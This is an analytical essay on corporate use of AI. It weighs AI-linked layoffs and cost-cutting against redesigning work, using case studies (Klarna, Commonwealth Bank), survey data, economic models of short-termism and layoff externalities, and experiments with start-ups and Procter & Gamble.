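Klarna does not seem to have lost many customers. Its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) shows revenue up 27 per cent from a year earlier. In the third quarter, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1,009 million, up 12 per cent, and 122 million active customers, up 7 per cent. Its adjusted operating result went from a loss of $14 million to a profit of $21 million, though it still made a net loss of $65 million.

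It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from AI in customer service, because Klarna also set aside less for bad loans: 0.56 per cent of the value of customers' purchases, down from 0.72 per cent. On purchases of $36.1 billion, that saved about $58 million in a single quarter, nearly as much as all the savings Siemiatkowski had credited to the assistant a year earlier. The savings figures are also Klarna's own, first published in a year when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even so, Klarna is the best-documented case in which a large cut in human customer service has mostly held up.

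### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse a much smaller cut completely. In 2025 the bank introduced a voice bot to answer calls and declared 45 customer service jobs redundant. The Finance Sector Union disputed that the bot had reduced the workload. It said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

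The bank backed down within weeks. A spokesperson told the human resources magazine HRD that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were therefore not redundant. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* treats the reversal as an early example of a wider pattern.

The case is weak evidence about what voice bots can do, since the bank may have misjudged how many calls would still reach its staff. It is better evidence about when to cut jobs, because a bank can count those calls before it decides how many people to dismiss. Because the union objected at once, the bank could keep experienced staff instead of recruiting and training new ones, which would have cost more.

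### Paying for AI with job cuts

More companies now link their layoffs to AI. HRD's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which US employers cited AI for 116,175 job cuts announced from January to August 2026, or 22 per cent of the total. But employers supply these reasons themselves, and a company may cite AI to avoid admitting that sales are weak. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called this "AI washing", according to IT Pro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI*. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, thinks general economic conditions influenced most of the recent cuts in customer service.

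Some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI has already taken over the work. In Gartner's August 2026 survey, 54 per cent of finance executives planned to fund next year's increase in AI spending by cutting administrative headcount and costs, Gibson reports. The other 46 per cent planned to use new money. Nauman Abbasi of Gartner complained that many finance chiefs treat AI as a cost-reduction project rather than as an investment in what the company can do.

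The 54 per cent overstates the role of layoffs because it combines them with other savings. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of organisations drew on savings from headcount or consultants, 23 per cent on the budgets of departments such as marketing, and 15 per cent on cuts to other software. Executives could evidently name more than one source, since the shares in the breakdown add up to more than 100 per cent. While 41 per cent of the companies planned overall workforce cuts in 2027, 43 per cent planned to employ more people.

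Only 4 per cent of organisations in Woollacott's breakdown were funding AI from savings that their existing AI had made. This counts against the savings-first argument, which depends on early AI projects paying for later ones. Companies that fund AI through layoffs instead lose staff before they know whether AI can do the work. Gartner warns that these companies may lose knowledge they need to make the new workflows function, and so reduce the return on the AI.

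Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other forms of automation. About 80 per cent reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among companies with high returns as among those with modest or negative returns. Gartner concluded that layoffs free up budget but do not produce returns.

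That conclusion goes further than the survey supports. If companies with good and bad returns were equally likely to cut staff, cutting was not associated with worse returns either. The comparison also treats a company that cut 1 per cent of its staff the same as one that cut 20 per cent. The survey is still evidence against the belief that reducing staff is enough to make an AI project pay. Gartner (2025) found something similar for cost-cutting in general. Nearly two-thirds of large public companies announced cost cuts between 2023 and mid-2025, most of them in three or more rounds, and they often failed to lower their operating expenses.

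### Forecasts and counts of rehiring

Claims that companies will have to take back the people they dismissed rest mostly on forecasts. In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It has also revised a longer-term forecast about individual employees. In June, Gartner (2026) expected that by 2029 companies would rehire "up to 30%" of those displaced by AI. By September, Gartner (2026) was predicting that 30% would need to be rehired, often at a significantly higher cost. In October, Gartner (2026) made the forecast conditional on companies failing to overhaul their workforce planning. These forecasts are the judgements of analysts at a company that sells advice on workforce planning.

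The available counts are lower but measure something different. The analytics firm Visier found that employers were rehiring 5.3 per cent of the employees they had dismissed, according to HRD. That figure covers all dismissals, not just those that employers blamed on AI. It also leaves out companies that give the old work to new recruits or move it to a cheaper country, which the research firm Forrester expects many to do. In a survey of UK technology leaders cited by IT Pro, a third said they had cut staff in favour of AI and later regretted it, but that regret could mean anything from a few difficult months to a serious loss.

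Even if Gartner's 30 per cent proves right, many of the cuts may still have saved money. Suppose the insurer in the table has to rehire 12 of its 40 clerks at their old pay, which costs $600,000 a year. It would then lose $500,000 a year with the $19 service but still save $900,000 a year with the $5 service. Rehiring therefore shows that a company cut too many people, but it may still have been right to cut some.

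### Junior staff and future expertise

Another objection to cutting jobs is that hiring fewer beginners to save money leaves companies short of experts later. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, such as simple claims, first drafts of contracts and small programming fixes. If AI does that work, a company may see no reason to hire them.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a company could lose expertise without intending to. AI produces work that looks competent, so managers assume it has replaced the skill behind the work and hire fewer people. Output holds up for a while because experienced staff catch the errors. Over time those people leave, and nobody remaining understands the company's systems well enough to fix an unfamiliar fault. Rohde calls the result "capability debt". He bases this account on other research, mostly on programming, and does not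 measure how often it occurs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a fall in junior employment using payroll records for US workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026. Catrinescu reports that in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment in this age group was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and the decline occurred only in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

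There is still disagreement about how much of this is due to AI. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, judges that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Recent evidence is also mixed. Entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year before, while senior postings were 14.7 per cent higher. But US employers surveyed in the spring planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new graduates, whereas the previous autumn they had planned to hire 2.4 per cent fewer.

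Some direct evidence also suggests that people lose skill when AI takes over part of their work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, although a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients. The study also covers only trained doctors, so it does not show that beginners fail to acquire a skill, or that a company suffers years later because it hired fewer beginners.

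The only evidence on those later effects comes from models. Catrinescu models a company with junior and senior staff, where people become experts by practising without AI on work where mistakes matter. As AI takes over more tasks, they get less of that practice. In her main scenario, demand for juniors is lowest in 2027, and the company runs short of seniors from 2032. The loss of output is zero until then, but reaches 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050.

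These dates depend on Catrinescu's inputs to the model. She imposed the pace of AI adoption, and she had no measured rate for how quickly AI absorbs the knowledge of experienced staff, which she treats as the model's least certain quantity. It is also an assumption that practice with AI teaches people too little. In the model, the junior share of staff eventually rises, from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035, which supporters of the objection might not expect. The share rises because AI lets cheaper juniors do more of the work that once required seniors.

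If the model is roughly right, the company's owners might reasonably accept the loss because it would come so late. At a cost of capital of 10 per cent, an amount due in nine years is worth about 42 per cent of its face value today, so the 1.5 per cent loss in 2035 is equivalent to a loss of about 0.6 per cent now. The owners would have to weigh that loss, and the larger ones that follow, against the wages saved every year in between. A single company can also hope to hire experts whom its rivals have trained. But that works only while enough rivals keep training them, so an industry could run short of experts even if every company in it had made a sensible choice for its owners.

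## Why would managers prefer quick savings to slower, larger gains?

Managers may choose quick savings over a larger, later gain because they care more about this year's profit or share price than the owners would want. They may also doubt that the later gain will arrive, or stand to lose authority if it does. These motives often lead to the same decision, so outsiders find it hard to tell which one led to it.

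### The same choice at two discount rates

Suppose an insurer can afford only one of two AI projects. A cost-cutting plan would save $10 million a year for three years, until rivals match it. A redesign of the claims process would cost $8 million a year for two years and then earn $15 million a year for the next eight. To compare them, an investor converts each future sum into its value today by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the money arrives.

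| Value today, in $ million | Discounted at 10% | Discounted at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting plan | 24.9 | 18.2 |
| Redesign that is certain to work | 52.3 | 15.1 |
| Redesign with an even chance of working | 19.2 | 2.1 |

If the insurer's cost of capital is 10 per cent and the redesign is certain to work, the redesign is worth more than twice as much as the cost-cutting plan. A manager who discounts at 30 per cent would choose to cut costs instead. The two plans are equally valuable at a discount rate of about 26 per cent, so a manager whose rate is only slightly above the cost of capital would still choose the redesign.

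Doubt about whether the redesign will work changes the choice more easily. If the redesign has an even chance of earning nothing after the insurer has spent the $16 million, it is worth $19.2 million at a 10 per cent discount rate, and even a patient manager would choose the cost cuts. The redesign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 59 per cent.

Managers also have a personal reason to be impatient, because they may leave before the gains arrive. Without discounting, the redesign takes just over five years to overtake the cost-cutting plan's total savings of $30 million. According to FCLTGlobal, the average tenure of a chief executive has fallen from eight years to 5.4 over the past decade. A chief executive who began the redesign on their first day would, on average, leave within months of its overtaking the cost-cutting plan, and a successor would get the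 credit for most of the gain.

### Why a redesign looks like a loss

Accounting makes the redesign look worse in its early years than it is. Suppose the insurer would otherwise earn a steady $40 million a year, and it spends the $16 million on training staff, reorganising departments and preparing data. Because this is intangible investment, most of it counts as a cost in the year it occurs, whereas the insurer could spread the cost of equipment over the eight years in which the equipment brought in money.

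| Reported profit, in $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting plan | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Redesign, money spent on training and reorganisation | 32 | 32 | 55 | 55 |
| Redesign, same money spent on equipment | 40 | 40 | 53 | 53 |

Total profit over the ten years is the same however the insurer spends the $16 million. But training cuts first-year profit by 20 per cent, whereas the cost-cutting plan raises it by 25 per cent. To an outsider, an insurer that chooses training may seem to have lost control of its costs.

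Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, calls such spending "invisible" investment because outsiders cannot separate it from higher operating costs. One of his examples is a company that temporarily gives clients extra attention to win their loyalty. Stein expected managers under pressure to cut this kind of investment first and spending on buildings and equipment last. By the same logic, a company that wants to impress investors with AI would cut retraining for its claims staff before it cut spending on computers.

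One company's history suggests that accounting can affect such decisions. In 1980 Analog Devices, a US semiconductor maker, set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology companies. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen ventures, usually in return for an option to take control or the right to use their inventions. The ventures' losses did not normally count against Analog's reported profits until accounting standards changed in 1985. From 1985 to 1987 these "venture expenses" averaged 18 per cent of profits.

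The change did not affect the ventures' prospects, but Analog's investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987. Its spending on its own research grew quickly over the same period, so Analog was not simply short of money. Stein called the case suggestive. It is not conclusive, because the company may have had other reasons to lose interest in outside ventures.

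### Stein's model of inflated profits

Stein's model explains why managers could keep inflating profits by skipping investments even if investors know they are doing it.

In the model, a company's profit has a lasting part and a one-off part. Investors see only the total, so they use it to estimate the lasting part. A manager can secretly add b to this year's profit by forgoing good investments, which lowers next year's profit by a larger amount, c(b). The larger b is, the better the investments the company gives up. The manager cares about future profits, but also about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some shares, fear a takeover or need to raise money from investors.

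Suppose investors believe that insurers of this kind add $3 million to their profit by putting off training. If the insurer reports $43 million, investors treat it as $40 million. If an honest manager pays for the training and reports $40 million, investors treat that as $37 million and undervalue the company. (This ignores the cost of training that the insurer put off in earlier years.) So the manager puts off the training, as investors expected, and the company loses the benefit of it even though nobody is fooled. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

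The size of the distortion follows from this equation:

c′(b) = ((1 + r) / (1 − π)) × (1 + πα / r)

Subtracting 1 from the left side gives the hurdle rate, the return managers require before they will invest. On the right, r is the discount rate shareholders use, and π is the fraction of their own shares that managers expect to sell at today's price. α is how much investors raise their profit forecast for every future year when this year's profit is $1 higher.

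With invented values of 10 per cent for r and 0.25 for α, an extra $1 million of profit this year raises the company's market value by $2.5 million. The hurdle rate is 10 per cent if managers expect to sell none of their shares, but about 30 per cent if they expect to sell 5 per cent of them. The cost-cutting plan beat the redesign at that higher rate. The comparison is rough, because a forgone investment in Stein's model reduces the following year's profit, whereas the redesign pays off over ten years.

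The pressure to choose quick savings over slower, larger gains is stronger where this year's profit is a good guide to future profit, as it is at many mature companies. Managers at a long-established insurer would therefore feel more pressure than those at an AI start-up that has not yet built its main product. Investors' willingness to fund loss-making start-ups is weak evidence that they would be equally patient with the insurer.

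Stein also disputed a common argument against the existence of short-termism, that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. If managers approve only projects with very high returns, each announcement is unusually good news, so prices would rise even if companies were investing too little. He acknowledged that his theory is hard to test, because managers are most likely to sacrifice the investments that show up least clearly in the accounts.

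Companies can also inflate their claims about AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) covers Chinese firms that talked about AI a lot before 2022 but invested relatively little in it. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these firms talked about AI even more and reduced their investment in it relative to others in their industry.

### What executives and investors say

Executives admit to some short-termism. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 of them for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Most said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' quarterly profit forecast, and more than three-quarters would give up some economic value for smoother profits. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites this survey and an earlier one in which companies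 set minimum returns for projects above their cost of capital. But an executive who would sacrifice a little value to avoid a bad quarter might still choose a project worth twice as much as the alternative.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a survey by Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives. It covered more than 350 heads of public companies and about 400 institutional investors between mid-October and mid-November 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success* reports that 53 per cent of the investors expected new AI projects to show a positive return within six months, compared with 16 per cent of chief executives at large companies (revenue of at least $10 billion). At mid-sized companies the share was 52 per cent, so the disagreement is between investors and the largest companies.

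Experience so far supports the more cautious chief executives. In a survey reported in Deloitte's *AI ROI*, most organisations said a typical use of AI took two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, and only 6 per cent said it took less than a year.

Investors who expect quick returns will not necessarily punish a company for slow ones. Paul Keary, the head of Teneo, said investors were starting to demand "real transformational change". The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 544 investors for its *2026 Global Investor Survey*. BCG's *Building Investor Confidence in AI Strategy* reports that 54 per cent named the outlook for long-term organic growth among their top five criteria for judging a company, more than named any other criterion, while 33 per cent named return on capital, up 8 percentage points from 2024. But 87 per cent expected AI to improve companies' underlying performance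 materially within two years. That would suit the cost-cutting plan better than the redesign, which earns nothing until its third year.

### Share prices after AI-related layoffs

On average, investors do not seem to reward companies for the quick savings from layoffs linked to AI. The researcher Mark Ma and his colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma reports that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that more than half of the individual reactions were negative or close to zero. The payments company Block was one of the exceptions, and its shares jumped.

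Goldman Sachs found that shares fell by about 2 per cent on average after companies announced layoffs and presented them as automation or restructuring, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*.

The broadcaster CNBC counted 23 companies in the S&P 500 index that had announced AI-related layoffs. The shares of 56 per cent of them later fell, by an average of 25 per cent, the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) reports. This is weak evidence that the layoffs hurt share prices, because 13 companies out of 23 is about what tossing a coin would give, and the count does not separate the effect of the layoffs from other influences on the shares. The newsletter Briefs notes that some of these companies were also struggling with tariffs and higher costs caused by the Iran war.

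Investors may also be reacting to what a layoff reveals about the company. Goldman found that companies making cuts had weaker profit growth and faster growth in debt and interest costs than others in their industry. Goldman's Joseph Briggs, whose work is described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), says companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. A layoff may save money and still lower the share price, because investors take it as a sign that business is worse than they had thought.

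The results suggest that a chief executive cannot count on raising the share price by announcing AI layoffs. They do not refute Stein's model, because investors in it see through the inflated profits. A better test of the model would be to measure how share prices respond when a company reports lower profits because it is paying for a redesign.

### Doubts about short-sighted markets

Many economists and legal scholars doubt that stock markets make companies short-sighted. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, observed in 2017 that critics had been making this accusation since around 1980. If they had been right, profits should have suffered by then, but US corporate profits were near record highs. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School argued in *Missing the Target* (2022) that serious short-termism should have reduced research spending across the economy, but that spending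 had grown. He also pointed to the high prices investors paid for technology companies whose profits lay far in the future.

Economy-wide figures cannot show whether shareholder pressure makes managers favour short-term gains, because profits and research might have grown faster without it. Investors can also see research spending more easily than reorganisation, since companies usually report it separately. By Stein's reasoning, managers would be less willing to cut research than training, so research could grow while companies neglected process redesign.

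In theory, an investor can profit from a ten-year project without waiting ten years. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that the share price should rise as soon as other investors recognise the project's value, so even someone who plans to sell next month gains. This works only if investors can judge the project, which is easier for a new factory than for a new way of settling claims.

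Market pressure can also favour growth over savings. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied companies that must divide their effort between sales growth and profit margins, and whose investors shift their emphasis from one to the other. When investors want growth, a manager who cares about the share price has reason to pursue it. Market pressure might therefore also lead a manager to rush into an AI product with poor prospects because it promises growth.

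Studies that compare public and private companies to try to isolate the effect of the stock market have produced conflicting results. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that private US companies invested more than similar public ones and responded more strongly to new opportunities, as the short-termism theory predicts. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021), who used US tax returns, found that public companies invested more than private ones, especially in research. Two opposing forces may both matter, because private companies don't face daily pressure from a share price but may find it harder to raise money for a project that loses $8 million a year at first. Neither study covers reorganisation around AI.

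### The AI Layoff Trap

Companies might also cut too many jobs even if every manager were patient. When Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. If they make similar cuts, many of their customers will have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why companies might cut jobs even when they foresee this loss of spending.

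The model has N identical companies that sell to the same customers. Each decides what fraction of its jobs to automate, and all decide at once. Automating a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate that depends on k. Dismissed workers replace part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, but still spend ℓ less on the companies' products per automated job. All N companies share this loss equally, so a company that automates a job keeps the whole saving but loses only ℓ/N in sales.

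Each company therefore automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs. If the companies could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit, they would automate only (s − ℓ)/k.

This example uses one of the paper's sets of illustrative values, converted into dollars. Seven companies pay a wage of $50,000, and AI does the same work for $15,000, saving $35,000 per job. Workers normally spend half their income on the companies' products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30 per cent of their pay. Each automated job therefore reduces the companies' combined sales by $17,500, but the company that automates it loses only $2,500 of that. With k set at $50,000, each company automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although 35 per cent would be best for them all. The table shows the change in one company's profit per original job, compared with no automation at any company.

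| | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Company automates 35% | +$3,060 | −$1,440 |
| Company automates 65% | +$5,310 | +$810 |

A company earns more by automating 65 per cent, whatever the others do. But when all seven do so, each gains $810 per job instead of the $3,060 it would gain if they all held back. The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows, because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales, and it disappears if there is only one company.

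This is a failure of coordination rather than patience. The companies foresee the harm perfectly, and caring more about the future would not change what is best for each of them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to call it an externality, a cost that one company imposes on others, because economists often use "coordination failure" for problems that companies could solve by talking. Talking would not help here, since each company would gain by breaking any promise it made.

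For the same reason, a tax on each automated job is the only policy Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examined that completely solves the problem in the model. In the example, the tax would be $15,000, the part of the lost sales that falls on other companies. Retraining workers reduces the problem by helping them replace their lost income, and so does giving them a share of profits. A universal basic income or a tax on profits does not change how much automation is best for each company.

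The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In the basic version, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the companies' products. Output stays the same, so weaker demand only lowers prices. The model includes the companies' loss from lower prices but not the customers' gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem remains. They accept that companies would instead automate too little if dismissed workers moved into better-paid jobs.

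They consider that unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees early signs of the same pattern with AI, and that workers aged 35 and over are the hardest hit. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The US economy has roughly 160 million jobs, so this many layoffs could not yet have much effect on companies' sales.

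The trap also does not explain why a company would prefer using AI to cut costs over redesigning its processes. Redesign can eliminate more jobs, as it did at Ford, and in that case it would reduce customers' spending more.

### Risk, ignorance and internal politics

Caution about a redesign may be reasonable. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of managers at large US companies thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37 per cent thought the exaggeration was deliberate and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. Senior managers who expect inflated forecasts may require a high projected return to correct for them. In the insurer's case, the redesign would be worth less than the cost-cutting plan if it earned under $8.8 million a year instead of the promised $15 million. A hurdle rate above the cost of capital is therefore weak evidence of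 impatience.

Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders would like. A shareholder with stakes in 50 companies can tolerate some failed redesigns, but a chief executive has only one job. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), half of the 640 chief executives surveyed said their job stability depended on getting AI strategy right. A manager in that position might choose a small, certain success over a gamble with a higher average return. That would harm shareholders, but the cause would be fear of failure rather than a preference for early money.

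Managers who prefer quick savings probably already know about the idea of redesign. Gartner surveyed 203 chief executives and other senior executives in April and May 2026, and 63 per cent thought that fundamentally redesigning how their company operates would be a powerful way to speed up returns from AI, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026).

They know much less about what AI earns. In the same survey, 44 per cent had difficulty demonstrating financial returns from AI to stakeholders (Gibson, 2026, *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns*). The consulting firm EY-Parthenon surveyed 1,200 chief executives in August and September 2026 and found that only 16 per cent had both a detailed, real-time view of what AI cost them and high confidence in the return (Neely, 2026, *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*). This uncertainty favours the cost-cutting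 plan, because its results are easier to measure. A manager may also struggle to find a good use for AI, or may want to wait for better systems.

The EY-Parthenon survey also offers some evidence that companies do not simply pocket the savings. In it, 48 per cent of chief executives said they reinvested productivity gains in growth, innovation or transformation. However, they were describing their own conduct, and "transformation" is a vague term.

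Internal politics may matter as much as investors do. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, point out that senior managers decide whether and how to use AI, and can use it to improve their own work and replace that of their subordinates. Keum and Wang analysed employer reviews on Glassdoor, where more than 12 million employees have anonymously described their workplaces. Within the same company, year and occupation, senior employees wrote about AI more positively than junior employees did. Senior employees linked it to strategy and productivity, while junior employees linked it to skills, careers and relations at work. Rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often employees mentioned AI as occupation did.

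The managers choosing between the two plans may therefore have something to lose from the redesign. A drafting assistant at the insurer threatens the clerks' jobs but leaves the managers' authority intact. If the insurer pays small claims without a manager's signature, some managers lose part of their job, and merging departments may eliminate other managers' positions entirely. Those managers could find many respectable reasons to prefer the assistant.

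Junior staff can also obstruct a redesign, because it depends on their knowledge of how the work is done. Ma found that employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews overall, and that companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. The causation could run in either direction, since people may like AI more at companies where it works well. But clerks who have seen colleagues lose their jobs to cost-cutting have little reason to help with a redesign.

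Keum and Wang studied attitudes, not investment decisions, so they did not test whether managers block redesigns that threaten their positions. If managers do block them, longer-term shareholders alone would not solve the problem, because managers at private companies with patient owners would have the same reason to protect themselves.

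## Does redesigning work around AI improve company results?

The best evidence that redesigning work around AI improves company results comes from a large experiment on start-ups. Those that were encouraged to redesign their work earned far more revenue than the others. The evidence from established companies is weaker. An experiment at Procter & Gamble measured the quality of employees' ideas but not the company's profits, and most other research relies on what people say about their own employers. That research links redesign with better results, but companies that are already doing well with AI may also find it easier to redesign their work.

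### An experiment on 515 start-ups

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, tested whether companies get more out of AI when they know how others have reorganised around it. They worked with 515 fast-growing start-ups from around the world. Every company received credits to spend on AI, access to leading models and technical training. The researchers then picked some of the companies at random and gave them case studies of firms that had built their workflows, teams and business models around AI. The rest attended workshops on general business skills, as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard explains in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

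Random assignment determined who saw the case studies, so well-run companies should have been about equally common in both groups. Both groups also had the same tools and technical training, so those can't explain the differences between the groups.

| Outcome | Start-ups that saw the case studies, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
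| Likelihood of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | no change |

The 18 per cent is a relative increase. If 40 in every 100 companies won a paying customer without the case studies, about 47 in 100 would have done so with them. The companies with the case studies used AI more mostly in product development and strategy, and they did not want fewer workers than the others. They seem to have used AI mainly to grow rather than to cut costs, though higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit.

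The experiment tested the effect of learning about redesign rather than the effect of redesign itself. Some of the extra uses of AI may only have sped up existing tasks. Founders who had just read about successful AI companies may also have worked harder or set higher goals for a few weeks.

### The mapping problem

Kim, Kim and Koning say the start-ups faced the mapping problem, which they define as "discovering where and how AI creates value within a firm's production process". The supplier of an AI model does not know which of its many uses would be worth most to a particular company, so the company has to search for them. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard observes that most leaders begin with obvious uses, such as a customer service chatbot or a tool that drafts emails.

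Someone who looks for AI uses in the insurer's writing will find the drafting assistant, while someone who follows the burst-pipe claim from start to finish will notice that it spends half its time in queues and may ask whether AI could eliminate some of the hand-offs. Both people could have the same software, training and budget and still get very different returns.

The mapping problem can keep a company from redesigning work even without short-termism. Founders usually own a large part of their company, so they have less reason than a hired chief executive to sacrifice its future for this year's profit. Yet the founders in the experiment overlooked valuable uses of AI unless someone showed them examples, even though they had free tools and training.

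Ignorance may matter less at large companies, where most of the senior executives in Gartner's survey already thought that a fundamental redesign would speed up returns. But they may still not know which process to redesign first.

### Two start-ups' redesigns

One start-up in the experiment used AI to prepare bids. Its system worked in sequence, from classification through compliance checks to pricing. The company hired no technical staff to build it. During the ten-week programme, the start-up's revenue went from zero to $40,000, with four paying customers.

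Another start-up provided field services, sending workers to customers' premises. It rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff as a sequence of AI modules.

A hypothetical boiler repair illustrates what such a change involves. In the usual arrangement:

1. A dispatcher takes the customer's call and chooses an engineer.
2. A scheduler finds a time that suits them both.
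3. The engineer repairs the boiler and reports back to the office.
4. A bookkeeper works out the charge and sends an invoice.
5. If the customer doesn't pay, a collections clerk reads the file and calls them.

A boiler repair company could give each office worker an AI assistant, but each worker would still have to wait for the previous one to finish and then read up on the job. If the company instead links AI modules in a sequence, the first records the job and every later one works from that record. The engineer's report triggers the invoice, and a missed payment date triggers a reminder. The customer may not get heating any sooner, because the engineer still has to mend the boiler, but the company gets paid faster and spends less on its office.

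The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that the real start-up's redesign fundamentally changed its costs. Koning co-directs a laboratory at the institute. The institute picked both companies to illustrate the findings, so they are probably among the more successful ones.

### Large gains for a few companies

The revenue gains from the case studies were largest among start-ups at or above the 90th percentile.

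The average can be misleading in such a case, as an invented example shows. Suppose each group has 100 companies. In the group without case studies, 90 companies earn $1,000 each and the other ten earn $20,000 each, an average of $2,900. In the group with case studies, 90 companies also earn $1,000 each, but the other ten earn $46,100 each. The average is then $5,510, or 1.9 times as high, although nine companies in ten have gained nothing.

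The real gains may have spread further than that, but a typical start-up would probably not nearly double its revenue by reading case studies. The 1.9 figure is also likely to be less reliable than the 12 per cent rise in completed tasks, because a few very successful companies can greatly change a group's average revenue.

If the results of redesign at established companies follow a similar pattern, most chief executives who try it can expect a modest gain or none, and may reasonably prefer a nearly certain saving.

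### From start-ups to established companies

Redesign is probably easier at a start-up than at an old insurer. A start-up is often setting up a process for the first time, whereas the insurer has to take apart an existing one while still paying claims. A start-up also has few people with a department to defend. Start-ups can double their revenue quickly because they have so little of it, and the bid-preparing company began with none.

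The software company that He and colleagues studied showed a similar contrast internally. AI clearly raised output in newer parts of the code but not in older ones.

On the other hand, an established company has many more processes in which to look for uses of AI, so it might gain more from a good search. It also has customers who would benefit from an improvement immediately. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more. That would require a similar experiment with large companies, lasting much longer than ten weeks.

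### Procter & Gamble's product ideas

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, reports an experiment with a narrower aim, involving 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, which makes products such as nappies and razors. Between May and July 2024, participants spent a day developing ideas for real problems from their own business units, such as a need for new packaging.

The company normally develops early ideas in small teams drawn from its commercial and research departments. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair with one person from each department, and with or without an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Expert graders scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI.

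The table shows how much better each arrangement did than one person without AI. Quality gains are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores varied among people working alone without AI.

| | People per proposal | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 2 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 1 | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 2 | 0.39 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 means the average proposal from one person with AI would beat about 64 per cent of the proposals from people working alone without it. The average proposal from a pair without AI would beat about 60 per cent of those.

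The results depend greatly on whether the company changes its teams. If it keeps its pairs and gives them AI, proposal quality rises by about 0.15, which is not statistically significant. If AI had no effect on pairs, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 24 per cent of the time. If the company instead replaces each pair with one person who has AI, it gets proposals of similar quality for half the labour, so 100 employees could produce 100 proposals in a day instead of 50.

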